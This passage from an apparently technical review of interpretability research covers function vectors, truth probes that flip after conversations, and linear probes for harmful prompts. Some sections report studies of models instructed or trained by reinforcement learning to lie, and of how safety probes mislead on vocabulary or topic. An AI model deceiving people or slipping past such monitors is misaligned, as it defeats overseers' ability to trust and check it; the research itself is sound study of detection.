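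They then added the vector to the activations of prompts that contained a query word but no examples. On queries that the model could answer when it saw ten examples, accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Adding the vectors also raised GPT-J's accuracy with 20 new templates from 6.2% to 40.0%, and the antonym vector often made the model complete *The word "x", means* with the opposite of x. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples.

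### Function vectors change with the question format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether function vectors represent the relation alone. They used seven relations (antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural), each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each combination had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

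Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, but differed less between languages. An earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), found that function vectors from open-ended prompts grouped by relation across languages, while those from multiple-choice prompts formed a separate group. The multiple-choice vectors still grouped together when the model had to write out the chosen word instead of a letter, so the answer's form does not explain the grouping.

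Opiełka and colleagues infer from the near-orthogonality that function vectors contain no relation component that is linearly accessible in every format. This doesn't follow. A function vector is a sum of averages, not a difference between two classes, so it also contains whatever all prompts of one format have in common. Suppose that the vector for relation r in format f is

v = m_f + g_r

where m_f depends only on the format, g_r depends only on the relation, and all these parts are at right angles. Let M and G be their squared lengths. Two relations in the same format then have a cosine of M/(M + G). The mean cosine within a format was about 0.90 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which would make M nine times as large as G. For one relation in two formats, the cosine is G/(M + G), or 0.10. The vectors would be nearly orthogonal even though g_r is identical in both formats. Subtracting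 each format's mean vector before comparing would show whether this is the case.

Another experiment by Opiełka and colleagues suggests that the formats share something. They repeated the head replacement across formats, inserting a head's average output from prompts in one format into shuffled prompts in another. In the same Llama model, an output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct answer to open-ended English questions by up to 0.23. From French to English, the largest increase was 0.41. From open-ended to multiple-choice questions, the increase was at most 0.02, perhaps because a single head isn't enough to make the model pick the right letter.

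### Choosing heads by what they represent

To find a representation that depends less on format, Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, or RSA, a method from neuroscience. It ranks heads by how they group the prompts:

1. Record the head's output at the last position for every prompt.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Make a second list of the same pairs, with a 1 if both prompts use the same relation and a 0 if not, whatever their formats.
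4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists, which compares the order of the values and not their size.

In this small example, antonyms and synonyms each have an open-ended and a multiple-choice prompt, which gives four prompts and six pairs of prompts. The similarities below are invented for two hypothetical heads.

| Pair of prompts | Same relation | Head X | Head Y |
|---|---|---|---|
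| antonym open, antonym choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| synonym open, synonym choice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| antonym open, synonym open | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| antonym choice, synonym choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| antonym open, synonym choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| antonym choice, synonym open | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Head X groups prompts by relation and scores 0.83, which is the highest possible score here because a list of zeros and ones has many ties. Head Y groups them by format and scores 0.

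In earlier cases, researchers split a probe's direction into a shared part and an environment-specific part. Opiełka and colleagues instead used RSA to select whole heads, discarding those in which format outweighs the relation. They added up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and called the sum a concept vector. This separates relation from format only partly. Concept vectors still had a mean cosine of 0.55 within a format, so some format information remains. The discarded heads may also contain a shared relation component. Head Y does, since its same-relation pairs are more similar than the pairs that share neither relation nor format.

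Few of the heads with the strongest causal effects also had the highest RSA scores. The top five heads in the two rankings didn't overlap in any model, and the top 20 shared at most four. The rankings were still somewhat related. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which has 1,024 heads, the top 100 in each ranking had 28 heads in common, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

### Steering when the format matches and when it changes

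To test steering, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix two tasks. Each prompt contains three examples of one relation, two examples of English-to-French translation, and an English query word. Without steering, the models tend to translate the query word. They added a function vector or concept vector for the first relation and measured how much the probability of the correct English answer rose.

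For the query "salty", the 70-billion-parameter Llama model initially assigned a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the largest increases in probability, in percentage points, after an antonym vector was added.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
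| open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts transferred the relation but also changed the language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly produced the bracket that comes before an answer letter. These increases are for a single query, but the pattern was similar over 100 prompts for each relation. Function vectors usually had larger effects when the format matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when it changed, though some function vectors also worked across formats for particular relations and models.

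One would expect the bracket if m_f makes up most of the function vector. The researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them, which also multiplies the format part. A function vector with the format's mean removed might therefore steer much better across formats, and would be a fairer comparison for the concept vector.

Concept vectors seem to strengthen a relation already in the prompt without changing the language of the answer. In a Spanish version of the test, antonym vectors from English prompts raised the probability of the Spanish antonym. But when the prompt had no examples, concept vectors in the 2025 paper produced the right answer in only 14% of cases in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% in the 70-billion one, compared with 50% and 58% for function vectors. Vectors of both kinds from multiple-choice prompts also had almost no effect on the mixed prompts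 in that paper, so the better result for concept vectors in 2026 may depend on the choice of heads and prompts.

It's unclear whether the models use the concept-vector heads when they answer ordinary questions. None of the top five concept-vector heads was among the top five causal heads, even when the researchers replaced outputs across formats. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads might detect the relation for other heads to carry out, or belong to a backup mechanism. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which ranks heads by a similar score, also notes that a high score does not prove causal use.

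### Relations without an invariant vector

The 2025 paper also looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next". One version of the task used familiar lists, such as "Monday → Tuesday". In the others, the model saw a row of letters or words mixed with symbols and had to name the item before or after an asterisk. No head in either Llama model had an RSA score above 0.16 for these relations, while the highest score for relations such as antonym and category was 0.75. Because of ties, the highest possible score is between 0.8 and 0.9 in both cases.

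The larger model nevertheless answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the others correctly. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that it does this without a general representation of "next", and they connect this to its failures on unfamiliar orders. In puzzles where the model had to give the next letter of a given alphabet, its accuracy fell from 35% with the normal alphabet to zero when they shuffled enough letters.

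The low scores don't rule out a shared direction. A head like Y contains a shared relation component but still scores 0, so 0.16 shows only that the relation doesn't dominate any head's output. A more direct test would be to train a probe to separate "previous" from "next" on familiar lists and test it on the rows with an asterisk. The versions may also involve different concepts, since knowing that Tuesday follows Monday requires recalling a memorised order, whereas finding the item after an asterisk requires locating a position in the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that their method would miss a nonlinear representation.

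### Rewording a question has a smaller effect

Two other studies from 2026 found vectors or subspaces that are much more stable across formats, but neither compared multiple-choice questions with other formats. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared eight wordings for each of 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For antonyms, the wordings included "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "What is the antonym of X?". Testing a vector from one wording on another gives 56 ordered pairs per task in each model, and 4,032 in total.

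For Llama-3.1-8B, steering accuracy hardly changed for most tasks:

| Task | Same wording | Other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| antonym | 74% | 74% |
| plural | 85% | 89% |
| past tense | 89% | 79% |
| English to Spanish | 83% | 66% |

Whether the two wordings had the same style, such as both being questions, also made no detectable difference. Nadaf reports the best accuracy over layers and steering strengths, which probably makes all these numbers somewhat too high. Every wording also names or describes the relation, so the vectors may mostly strengthen an instruction already in the prompt, as concept vectors do.

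Nadaf also uses the term function vector, but for the mean activation after correct examples minus the mean activation after incorrect ones in the same wording. The subtraction cancels anything that depends only on the wording, including m_f. This could explain why Nadaf's vectors transfer well and those of Opiełka and colleagues do not, but so could the greater similarity between Nadaf's prompts. Applying Nadaf's method to multiple-choice prompts would help decide between these explanations. Comparing the vectors by cosine similarity would not help, because it explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variance in transfer accuracy beyond what the task alone explained. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity has a similar weakness for truth probes.

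Tang, Jiang and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, 2026) looked for a shared subspace instead of one vector per task. They gave Llama-3-8B examples of 34 factual relations, such as country and capital, and recorded activations at layer 30 of 32. They found the directions along which these activations covary with the vectors that the model's output stage uses for the correct answers. The leading 73 of 4,096 dimensions covered 98% of this shared variation.

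To test the subspace, they ran each query with good examples and again without usable ones, then replaced only the second activation's component in the subspace:

h_new = h_bad + P(h_good − h_bad)

Here P projects onto the 73 dimensions. Accuracy was 66.0% with good examples and 40.0% without them. Replacing those 73 dimensions raised the lower accuracy to 60.5%, which restored 79% of the difference. Replacing the other 4,023 dimensions restored none of it.

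Tang and colleagues also wrote five relations in three formats: symbolic, question-and-answer and longer prose. As in Nadaf's study, they began with a subtraction, in this case subtracting the activation for the same format without examples. They then measured grouping with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for compact, separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Within the subspace, the score was 0.41 for groups by relation and −0.01 for groups by format. In the remaining dimensions, it was 0.02 by relation and 0.17 by format.

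Both studies therefore provide evidence that differently worded open-ended questions share a component that can change the model's answers, but they probably measure it at different stages. Nadaf's vectors work best in early layers and do not point towards the answer words, which suggests that they act more like an instruction. Tang and colleagues' subspace comes from the answers, two layers before the end of the network, so it may contain the answer rather than the relation. Replacing the activation for "France" with one from a good prompt could simply insert "Paris". The grouping by relation could also come from the answers, because the answers to one relation are similar words, such as capital cities. Taking the replacement from a prompt about a different country would show which is true. If the subspace encodes the relation, the model should still answer "Paris", but if it encodes the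 answer, the model should name the other country's capital.

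## Factuality before and after a conversation

The same question can get a different answer later in a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a truth probe when the answer changes. The environments here are the contexts before the question: nothing, a game, a conversation or a story.

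### Scoring both answers to a question

Their main model was the instruction-tuned, 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They used yes/no questions, balanced so that "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often. Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

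The researchers put each question into the prompt twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and took the activation at the answer word. This let them score answers that the model would not have given itself. They trained a logistic probe on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual, and summarised its performance with a margin score:

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

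Here φ = w·h + b is the probe's score before it becomes a probability, a_i⁺ is the factual answer to question q_i, and a_i⁻ is the non-factual answer. A negative margin means the non-factual answers score higher overall.

The constant b cancels in each difference, and so does any vector that a conversation adds to all activations. A general tendency to score "Yes" higher also cancels, because "Yes" is the factual answer to half of the questions. A moved threshold therefore can't make the margin negative. But a negative margin doesn't mean every question has flipped, since a few large differences can outweigh many small ones.

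### From opposite day to chakras

In the first experiment, the user says that today is opposite day and asks for reversed answers. Two examples follow, and in one the model says that all Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica. Before this prompt, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to new generic questions. The separation weakened after the announcement and reversed after the examples, so non-factual answers now scored as more factual. Scores also reversed for a probe for ethical answers, and for both kinds of probe in Qwen3 14B.

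Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give. That is normally the factual answer, but not under the opposite-day prompt, much as in the expectation-inverted statements of Ying and colleagues. So they retrained the probe on generic questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, keeping the labels factual in both cases. They used this second probe in their later probing experiments.

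They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not taken part in, as though it had written the replies. One was a published conversation about the model's own consciousness. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma's own answers changed as follows:

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
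|---|---|---|---|---|
| general facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| the model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The probe's margin followed the same pattern, staying roughly constant for generic questions and becoming negative for questions on the conversation's topic. The stability on generic questions may come partly from the choice of layer, because the researchers chose it partly by how well the probe classified generic questions in these same contexts. The flip on topic questions doesn't depend much on that choice, since it appeared in nearly all layers where factuality was decodable. The percentages for consciousness are all multiples of 1/22, so that question set may contain only 22 questions.

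Having a live conversation instead of replaying one made little difference. When the researchers sent nearly the same user messages about consciousness and let Gemma write its own replies, the topic questions flipped again. The flip was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed.

Two further tests show that the margin can move quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin on consciousness questions swung back and forth depending on which side the model was voicing. In the chakras conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the user reveals that the model is under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the chakras margin most of the way back towards factual answers, though not above zero.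 It also lowered the margin on generic questions, although Gemma answered 94.8% of them correctly, so the margin doesn't always match the model's answers.

Stories had much less effect than the conversations did. After Gemma had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin on related questions barely moved. It moved somewhat more after a story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious.

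In the last experiment, the researchers trained another direction on activations just before the answer and used it to steer Gemma. Adding this direction to the activations in an empty context made Gemma answer "Yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, adding it made Gemma answer "No" more often to questions about chakras. On consciousness questions, steering had similar effects before and after the conversation.

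### A moving direction and moving content

Let Δ_q(c) be the activation for the factual answer to question q minus the activation for the other answer, both after context c. Each question contributes w·Δ_q(c) to the margin. This number can become negative for at least three reasons.

In the first, the concept's direction has moved. If the difference between factual and non-factual answers is the same vector g_c for every question, and a conversation turns that vector far enough away from w, the old probe ranks answers in reverse. In the second, the direction g stays fixed, but the conversation changes which answer the model places on the factual side:

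Δ_q(c) = τ_q(c)·g

with τ_q(c) equal to +1 or −1. "Chakras are real" has moved to the side where the model puts true statements, and the probe reports its new position correctly. In the third explanation, w never measured factuality. It measured whether an answer fits the role the model is playing, and in an empty context that role is a truthful assistant.

The generic questions count against the simple form of the first explanation. If one direction for all questions had turned by more than 90 degrees, they would have flipped too. The direction could still have turned by less, or turned only for questions about chakras. A turn only for chakra questions is hard to distinguish from moving content. If every answer about chakras changes sides, then Δ_q(c) = −g for all of them, and the activations are the same whether we call this a reversed direction or reversed content.

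The two accounts predict different results only when some claims within a topic should flip and others shouldn't. Gemma still answered about a third of the consciousness questions correctly after that conversation. If the margin for each of those questions stayed positive while the rest became negative, that would favour the account in which the content moves. If all the margins became negative, the direction for the topic would have turned.

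Other research suggests that context does change the fitted direction, at least in some layers. *How Context Shapes Truth*, by Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, compares truth vectors computed with and without added context in four language models. The two vectors were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in middle layers. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't decode factuality reliably before about layer 24, so the flips they found occur in later layers, where this evidence suggests context should rotate the direction less.

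The steering result does not clearly support the first explanation, though it looks like the best evidence for it. If a fixed direction always pushed the model towards "Yes", adding it should never produce "No", wherever the content lies. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that this direction comes from a different position in the text, so it does not test the representations behind the margin. Its training data also included opposite-day prompts. If their labels followed the true answer rather than the model's reply, the direction would encode "the true answer is yes", and a model that reverses its answers would then answer "No" even though the direction had not changed.

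The results from the scripted argument and the stories both support an explanation based on roles. The subject stays the same throughout the argument, but the margin changes with the speaker. The stories contain plenty of false content, but the model tells them as fiction and doesn't assert them. Lampinen and colleagues also interpret the results as role-play, not as a change in what the model believes. This fits the third explanation, but also a version of the second in which the role determines where the content goes. The two differ in that, under the third, another direction could still separate factual from non-factual answers after the conversation.

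### Why opposite-day training did not prevent the flips

The retrained probe was meant to rule out the third explanation, and it rules out one form of it. Three features could distinguish the factual answer from the other one: whether it is true, whether the model should give it in this context, and whether the character the model is playing would believe it. On opposite day the second feature reverses, but the third doesn't, because someone playing the game still has the real answer in mind and says the opposite.

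| Context and questions | True | Answer to give | Held true by the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| no context, generic | + | + | + |
| opposite day, generic | + | − | + |
| chakras conversation, generic | + | + | + |
| chakras conversation, topic | + | − | − |

The first and third features agree in the first two rows, which are the training data. A probe for truth and a probe for what the character holds true would therefore give the same answers on those data. The two features differ only in the last row, where the probe failed.

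Suppose for simplicity that the three features lie on axes at right angles, with strengths a, b and c, and equal noise on every axis. The difference of means without context is (a, b, c), and on opposite day it is (a, −b, c). As with affirmative and negated statements, the original probe reverses if the part that changes sign is longer than the rest, and training on equal amounts of both contexts cancels that part, which leaves (a, 0, c). For the topic questions after the conversation, the difference is (a, −b, −c), and along the retrained direction it comes to

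a² − c²

The retrained probe therefore still gives reversed answers if c is larger than a. Adding an environment removes only the features that disagree with the label in that environment. Cancelling the third axis would require another environment in which a character sincerely holds false views, and even that might leave other axes.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing" and studies it with a game. The prompt tells a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe on either label gives the same probe. With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so this probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the prescribed answer must add to 1.

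In a Gemma-2-9B model that reinforcement learning had taught to deceive rivals, a probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. So a reversed probe doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth. Jayabahu cautions that the second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and that the bit appears in the prompt, so the model may just keep a copy of it. Facts about chakras have to come from the model's training, so the truth about them might be harder to recover.

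The same experiments show that retraining a probe can exaggerate how far a direction moves. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 system prompts for the game, trained a probe on ally conversations under one of them, and applied it unchanged to the other 14. Its AUROC in rival conversations stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Training a new probe for each prompt gave values from 0.080 to 1.000. With one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both classified ally conversations perfectly. The new probes that scored low had picked up a different feature, even though a direction that separated true from false was still there. The angle between two fitted truth vectors can be large for the same reason.

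### Adding a premise

The chakras conversation both changes the role and asserts false claims. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied assertions without a role by placing a premise before a statement. In one example, the premise is that December is during the winter in New York, and the statement is that days there are shortest in December. They labeled the premise correct or incorrect in the prompt. They probed two Llama 2 models and two versions of OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

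They distinguish three kinds of belief a probe could measure. A prior belief doesn't depend on the premise. A conditional belief depends on whether the prompt labels the premise correct or incorrect, so labelling it incorrect should make a statement that follows from the premise less probable. A marginal belief depends on the model's own judgement of the premise, so the prompt's label shouldn't matter.

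Schouten and colleagues trained probes on statements without premises, but the probes' outputs still depended on premises in the prompt. In Llama2-7b, a logistic probe gave statements that follow from their premises an average probability of 0.78 when the prompt presented the premises as correct, and 0.59 when it presented them as incorrect. For statements that contradict their premises, the averages were 0.24 and 0.41. These shifts occur along a single fixed direction, so they are an example of moving content. They look more like conditional beliefs than marginal ones. In its later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo leaned further towards treating the prompt's claims as true.

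An intervention by Schouten and colleagues supports this. They moved Llama2-13b's representation of a premise towards "false" along the truth direction, without changing the text. The probability of statements that follow from the premise then fell by up to about ten percentage points. A claim's position along the direction therefore affects the positions of later claims. Something similar could happen in the chakras conversation, with each accepted claim shifting related ones the same way.

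Much of the movement has nothing to do with logic, though. Random characters or an unrelated premise, put in place of the real premise, changed the probe's output about as much as the real premise did. For probes trained with premises in the prompt, this irrelevant text had a little over half the effect of the real premise. Some of the shift after a long conversation could also come from the presence of other text, although the results for generic questions in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments suggest that this part is small.

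### Telling a model to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements as true or false, and told them to be honest, told them to be dishonest, or said nothing about honesty. For simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 97% under the honest prompt to 10% under the dishonest one. Other models followed the dishonest instruction less well. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell to 49%, about what guessing would give, and Mistral-7B's fell only to 92%.

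Long and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each of the three prompts, on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B, to predict the answer that the instruction called for. The probes worked well under all three prompts and were most accurate in the middle layers. Under the dishonest prompt, the requested answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts the requested answer also predicts the truth once its sign is reversed. The result therefore shows that truth remains linearly decodable under each instruction. Long and colleagues also infer that later layers turn a preserved truth signal into a lie, and that a single boundary separates the answers under every prompt. But separately trained probes don't show whether the direction stays the same, which would require testing the honest-prompt probe on the dishonest prompts.

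They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average features under the honest and dishonest prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under the honest and neutral prompts kept a cosine similarity above 0.95. Long and colleagues conclude that dishonest instructions reshape the truth direction. However, they averaged over true and false statements together, which largely removes the difference between the two. The remaining change is a shift common to all statements, as in environment C at the start, which moves the threshold without turning the direction. The features that changed most may simply reflect the instruction to lie.

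### Roles that leave the probe almost unchanged

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that role-playing moved truth probes only slightly. If the probes generally measured what fits a role, any convincing role should move them. The study had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and scored false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light. It compared these with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

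With a system prompt describing the character, the model answered every question about its identity in character. For all 15 characters, the false statements that the character would have believed scored higher relative to the others, so the role had some effect. But Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting left the model's representation of truth largely intact. Even after fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, those false statements had moved only 5% of the way from typical false statements to typical true ones.

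Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain statements rather than "Yes" and "No" answers, which might explain why their results differ from Gemma's flips. They also took activations at the end of a statement in the user's message, but report that placing the statement in the model's own reply changed little. The difference might also come from what the model had already said. Their system prompts describe a character, and the example answers they tried in other tests give biographical details, whereas in the chakras conversation the model had spent several turns asserting the claims that the questions are about. Replaying the same words as a transcript quoted by the user, with none of them in the model's own turns, would show how much of the flip depends on the model appearing to have said them.

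## Harmful prompts and verb agreement: a shared direction plus a correction for each environment

Companies that run chatbots can use linear probes on the model's activations to flag harmful requests. Users will raise topics and write in styles that the probe's training data lacked. Most users ask for nothing harmful, so even a low rate of false alarms affects many people. The environments here are topics, kinds of harm and collections of prompts. With labelled examples from several environments, one can fit a single direction to all the data, a separate direction to each environment, or a shared direction plus a correction for each environment.

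### Recognising words instead of harm

Harmful and harmless training prompts usually come from different collections, which differ in much besides harm. Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that detectors of malicious prompts need testing on data from other sources, because a direction may pick up vocabulary or prompt format. Some of their test sets pair harmful prompts with harmless versions that keep the same sentence structure.

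In an exploratory report on the open model Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace measured how well a probe can detect harmful prompts from their wording alone. They used 39 versions of the model from different points in its training, from the untrained network to the finished assistant. The harmful prompts came from seven categories of the BeaverTails dataset: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violations and violence. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For each category, they computed a difference of means at layer 15 from 1,000 prompts and tested it on up to 150 new ones.

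AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher in the untrained network. Random weights contain no knowledge of harm, but they turn different words into different activations, so a direction can still separate prompts about weapons from prompts about recipes. When a language model paraphrased the test prompts, AUROC for the early versions of the network fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. AUROC on the paraphrased prompts then rose unevenly during training and was high again in the finished model, so that model's activations must carry something more general than vocabulary, which could be either harm or topic.

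On Wang and colleagues' matched prompts, where only the harmful content had changed, the untrained network had an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.7, and later versions of the network improved more steadily. In another version of the test set, the harmless prompts were also paraphrased, and AUROC rose again for the early networks. Only the harmless prompts had been paraphrased, so the paraphraser's style had probably become a new cue. The untrained network is a useful control for this kind of mistake, because any score above chance must come from the form of the text.

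Maruyama and Pace also compared the directions for the seven categories. Violence and non-violent crime were among the closest to the direction for all harm together, and privacy was the furthest. They conclude that harm has a shared component and parts specific to each category. But some of the shared component may come from the design. Each category's direction is its own mean minus the same Alpaca mean, so whatever sets Alpaca apart appears in all seven. If the seven category means and the Alpaca mean were equally far from a common centre, in unrelated directions, any two category directions would still have a cosine of 0.5. The shared Alpaca mean would also help explain why much of the pattern was visible before training. Using harmless prompts that match each category's topic and style would reduce the problem.

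Technical vocabulary can mislead a detector in the same way. The name of a toxin may be a good sign of a harmful request in everyday chats, but scientists also use it in harmless work. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, report that probes for dangerous biological and chemical requests raise false alarms on such text, even though earlier training data included plenty of harmless expert material. They attribute these errors partly to the rule that combines many scores into one.

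These probes score each token (a word or part of a word) and average the scores over the latest 16 tokens. During training, the earlier method combined these averages with weights that rise exponentially with the score, so a few high averages could decide the result. He et al. instead take the mean of the eight highest averages. They also penalize uneven scores within harmless exchanges.

At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless exchanges, their probe caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than the earlier method. If the earlier method caught 60%, for example, the new one would catch about 81%. AUROC rose much less, from 0.974 to about 0.982, because it averages over all thresholds and barely reflects performance at the strict ones that a chatbot needs. The gain also depended on the domain. On a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates, it was 1.6 to 7.9 percentage points for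 chemistry, but at most 1.1 points for general high-stakes conversations.

The new rule may not require several pieces of evidence, although He and colleagues intend it to. The 16-token windows move forward one token at a time, so a single high-scoring token raises the averages of 16 consecutive windows, and the eight highest averages can all be high because of that token. The penalty on uneven scores may therefore matter more than the number of windows.

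### CARE and induced correlations

A better rule for combining scores still applies the same direction to every topic. Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE) instead models the differences between environments. *Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2026), whose abstract is on the ICLR conference website, introduces the method. CARE splits a concept's representation into an invariant direction that the environments share and environment-specific directions that capture the variation between contexts. These correspond to w_0 and d_e. Earlier cases separated them less directly, by erasing general directions or discarding attention heads that mostly encode format.

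CARE's two test tasks are detecting harmful prompts and subject-verb agreement, where a verb has to match its subject in number, as "is" matches "key" in "The key to the cabinets is on the table". Agreement follows from grammar, so its labels are less open to dispute than labels for harm. In both tasks, the datasets differ in how strongly the concept label correlates with an attribute of the environment.

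Researchers can induce such a correlation by choosing which examples to include. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations Under Provenance-Related Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses sampling in this way to vary the shift between training and test data when texts come from several institutions. Suppose that y is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and that a is +1 for prompts about biology and −1 for all others. Both values of each are equally common, and the activation is

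h = μ + y·g + a·t + noise

The concept moves activations along g, and the topic moves them along t. If y and a have correlation ρ, the average of a is ρ among harmful prompts and −ρ among harmless ones, so the difference of means is 2(g + ρt). A correlation of 0.8 means that 90% of the biology prompts are harmful, compared with 10% of the others. If the correlation in the test data is ρ′ and the two directions are at right angles, harmful prompts score higher along g + ρt by an average of

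2(‖g‖² + ρρ′‖t‖²)

When the correlation changes from 0.8 in training to −0.8 in testing, the average scores reverse once ‖t‖² is more than about 1.56 times ‖g‖².

However, a single direction is enough to solve this problem. Within biology, t adds the same vector to every prompt, so the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is 2g, as it is for other topics. Balancing the labels within each topic is enough to recover g, and so is training one direction with a separate constant b for each topic. Corrections become necessary only if harm itself changes the activations differently in biology, which adds a term y·a·u to the formula. With equal noise on all axes, the best directions are then g + u for biology and g − u for other topics, so the corrections are u and −u. The negation example had the same form, with t_P in place of u.

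According to its abstract, CARE performs robustly under these shifts, both in detecting the concept and in changing the model's representation of it. The abstract gives no equations, scores or comparison methods, so it doesn't show how much CARE gains over a single probe trained on balanced data, which would already do well if only t varies. The abstract also describes a fitted CARE model as revealing whether a concept has a unified representation or needs several directions. Whether a fitted model can show this depends on how one defines the shared direction.

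### One probe, many probes or something in between

Suppose that environments do need different directions and that each has only a limited number of labelled examples. A pooled probe learns one direction from all the data and ignores the differences. Separate probes can follow the differences, but each must learn thousands of weights from its own examples. Statisticians face the same choice when they estimate how well a treatment works in different hospitals. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, write the general model as

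θ_r = θ_0 + δ_r

where r is a hospital, a person or some other unit, θ_0 is common to all units and δ_r is the unit's departure from it. Apart from the names, this is w_e = w_0 + d_e. Pooling sets every departure to zero, while separate fits leave the departures unrestricted. Partial pooling lies in between. It assumes that departures vary around zero and pulls each unit's estimate towards the shared value, more strongly when the unit has little data.

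The strength of the pull follows from a short calculation for a single probe weight. Let τ² be the variance of the true weight between environments (this τ has nothing to do with the truth values in earlier formulas). An estimate ŵ_e from n examples has a sampling variance of σ²/n. If we give this estimate a share λ and the shared value w_0 the remaining 1 − λ, the expected squared error is

(1 − λ)²τ² + λ²σ²/n

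The first term comes from pulling the estimate away from the environment's true weight, and the second from sampling noise. Their sum is smallest when

λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

With τ² = 1 and σ² = 25, this gives:

| Examples in the environment | Share λ for its own estimate | Error of a separate probe | Error of the shared value | Error with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
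| 25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 225 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With 25 examples, sampling noise is as large as the variation between environments, so partial pooling gives equal weight to the shared direction and the environment's own probe, and its error is half that of either one alone. With 225 examples, partial pooling hardly differs from training a separate probe.

The table treats w_0 as known. If we estimate it as the average over E environments of equal size, the error with partial pooling becomes (σ²/n)·(λ + (1 − λ)/E). For five environments with 25 examples each, the error is 0.6 instead of 0.5. With a single environment it is 1, so partial pooling doesn't reduce the error.

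We also need to estimate τ². The variance of the separate estimates across environments is τ² + σ²/n on average, so we subtract the sampling variance, σ²/n. With five environments the result is rough, because a variance estimated from five normally distributed values has a typical error of about 70% of the true variance.

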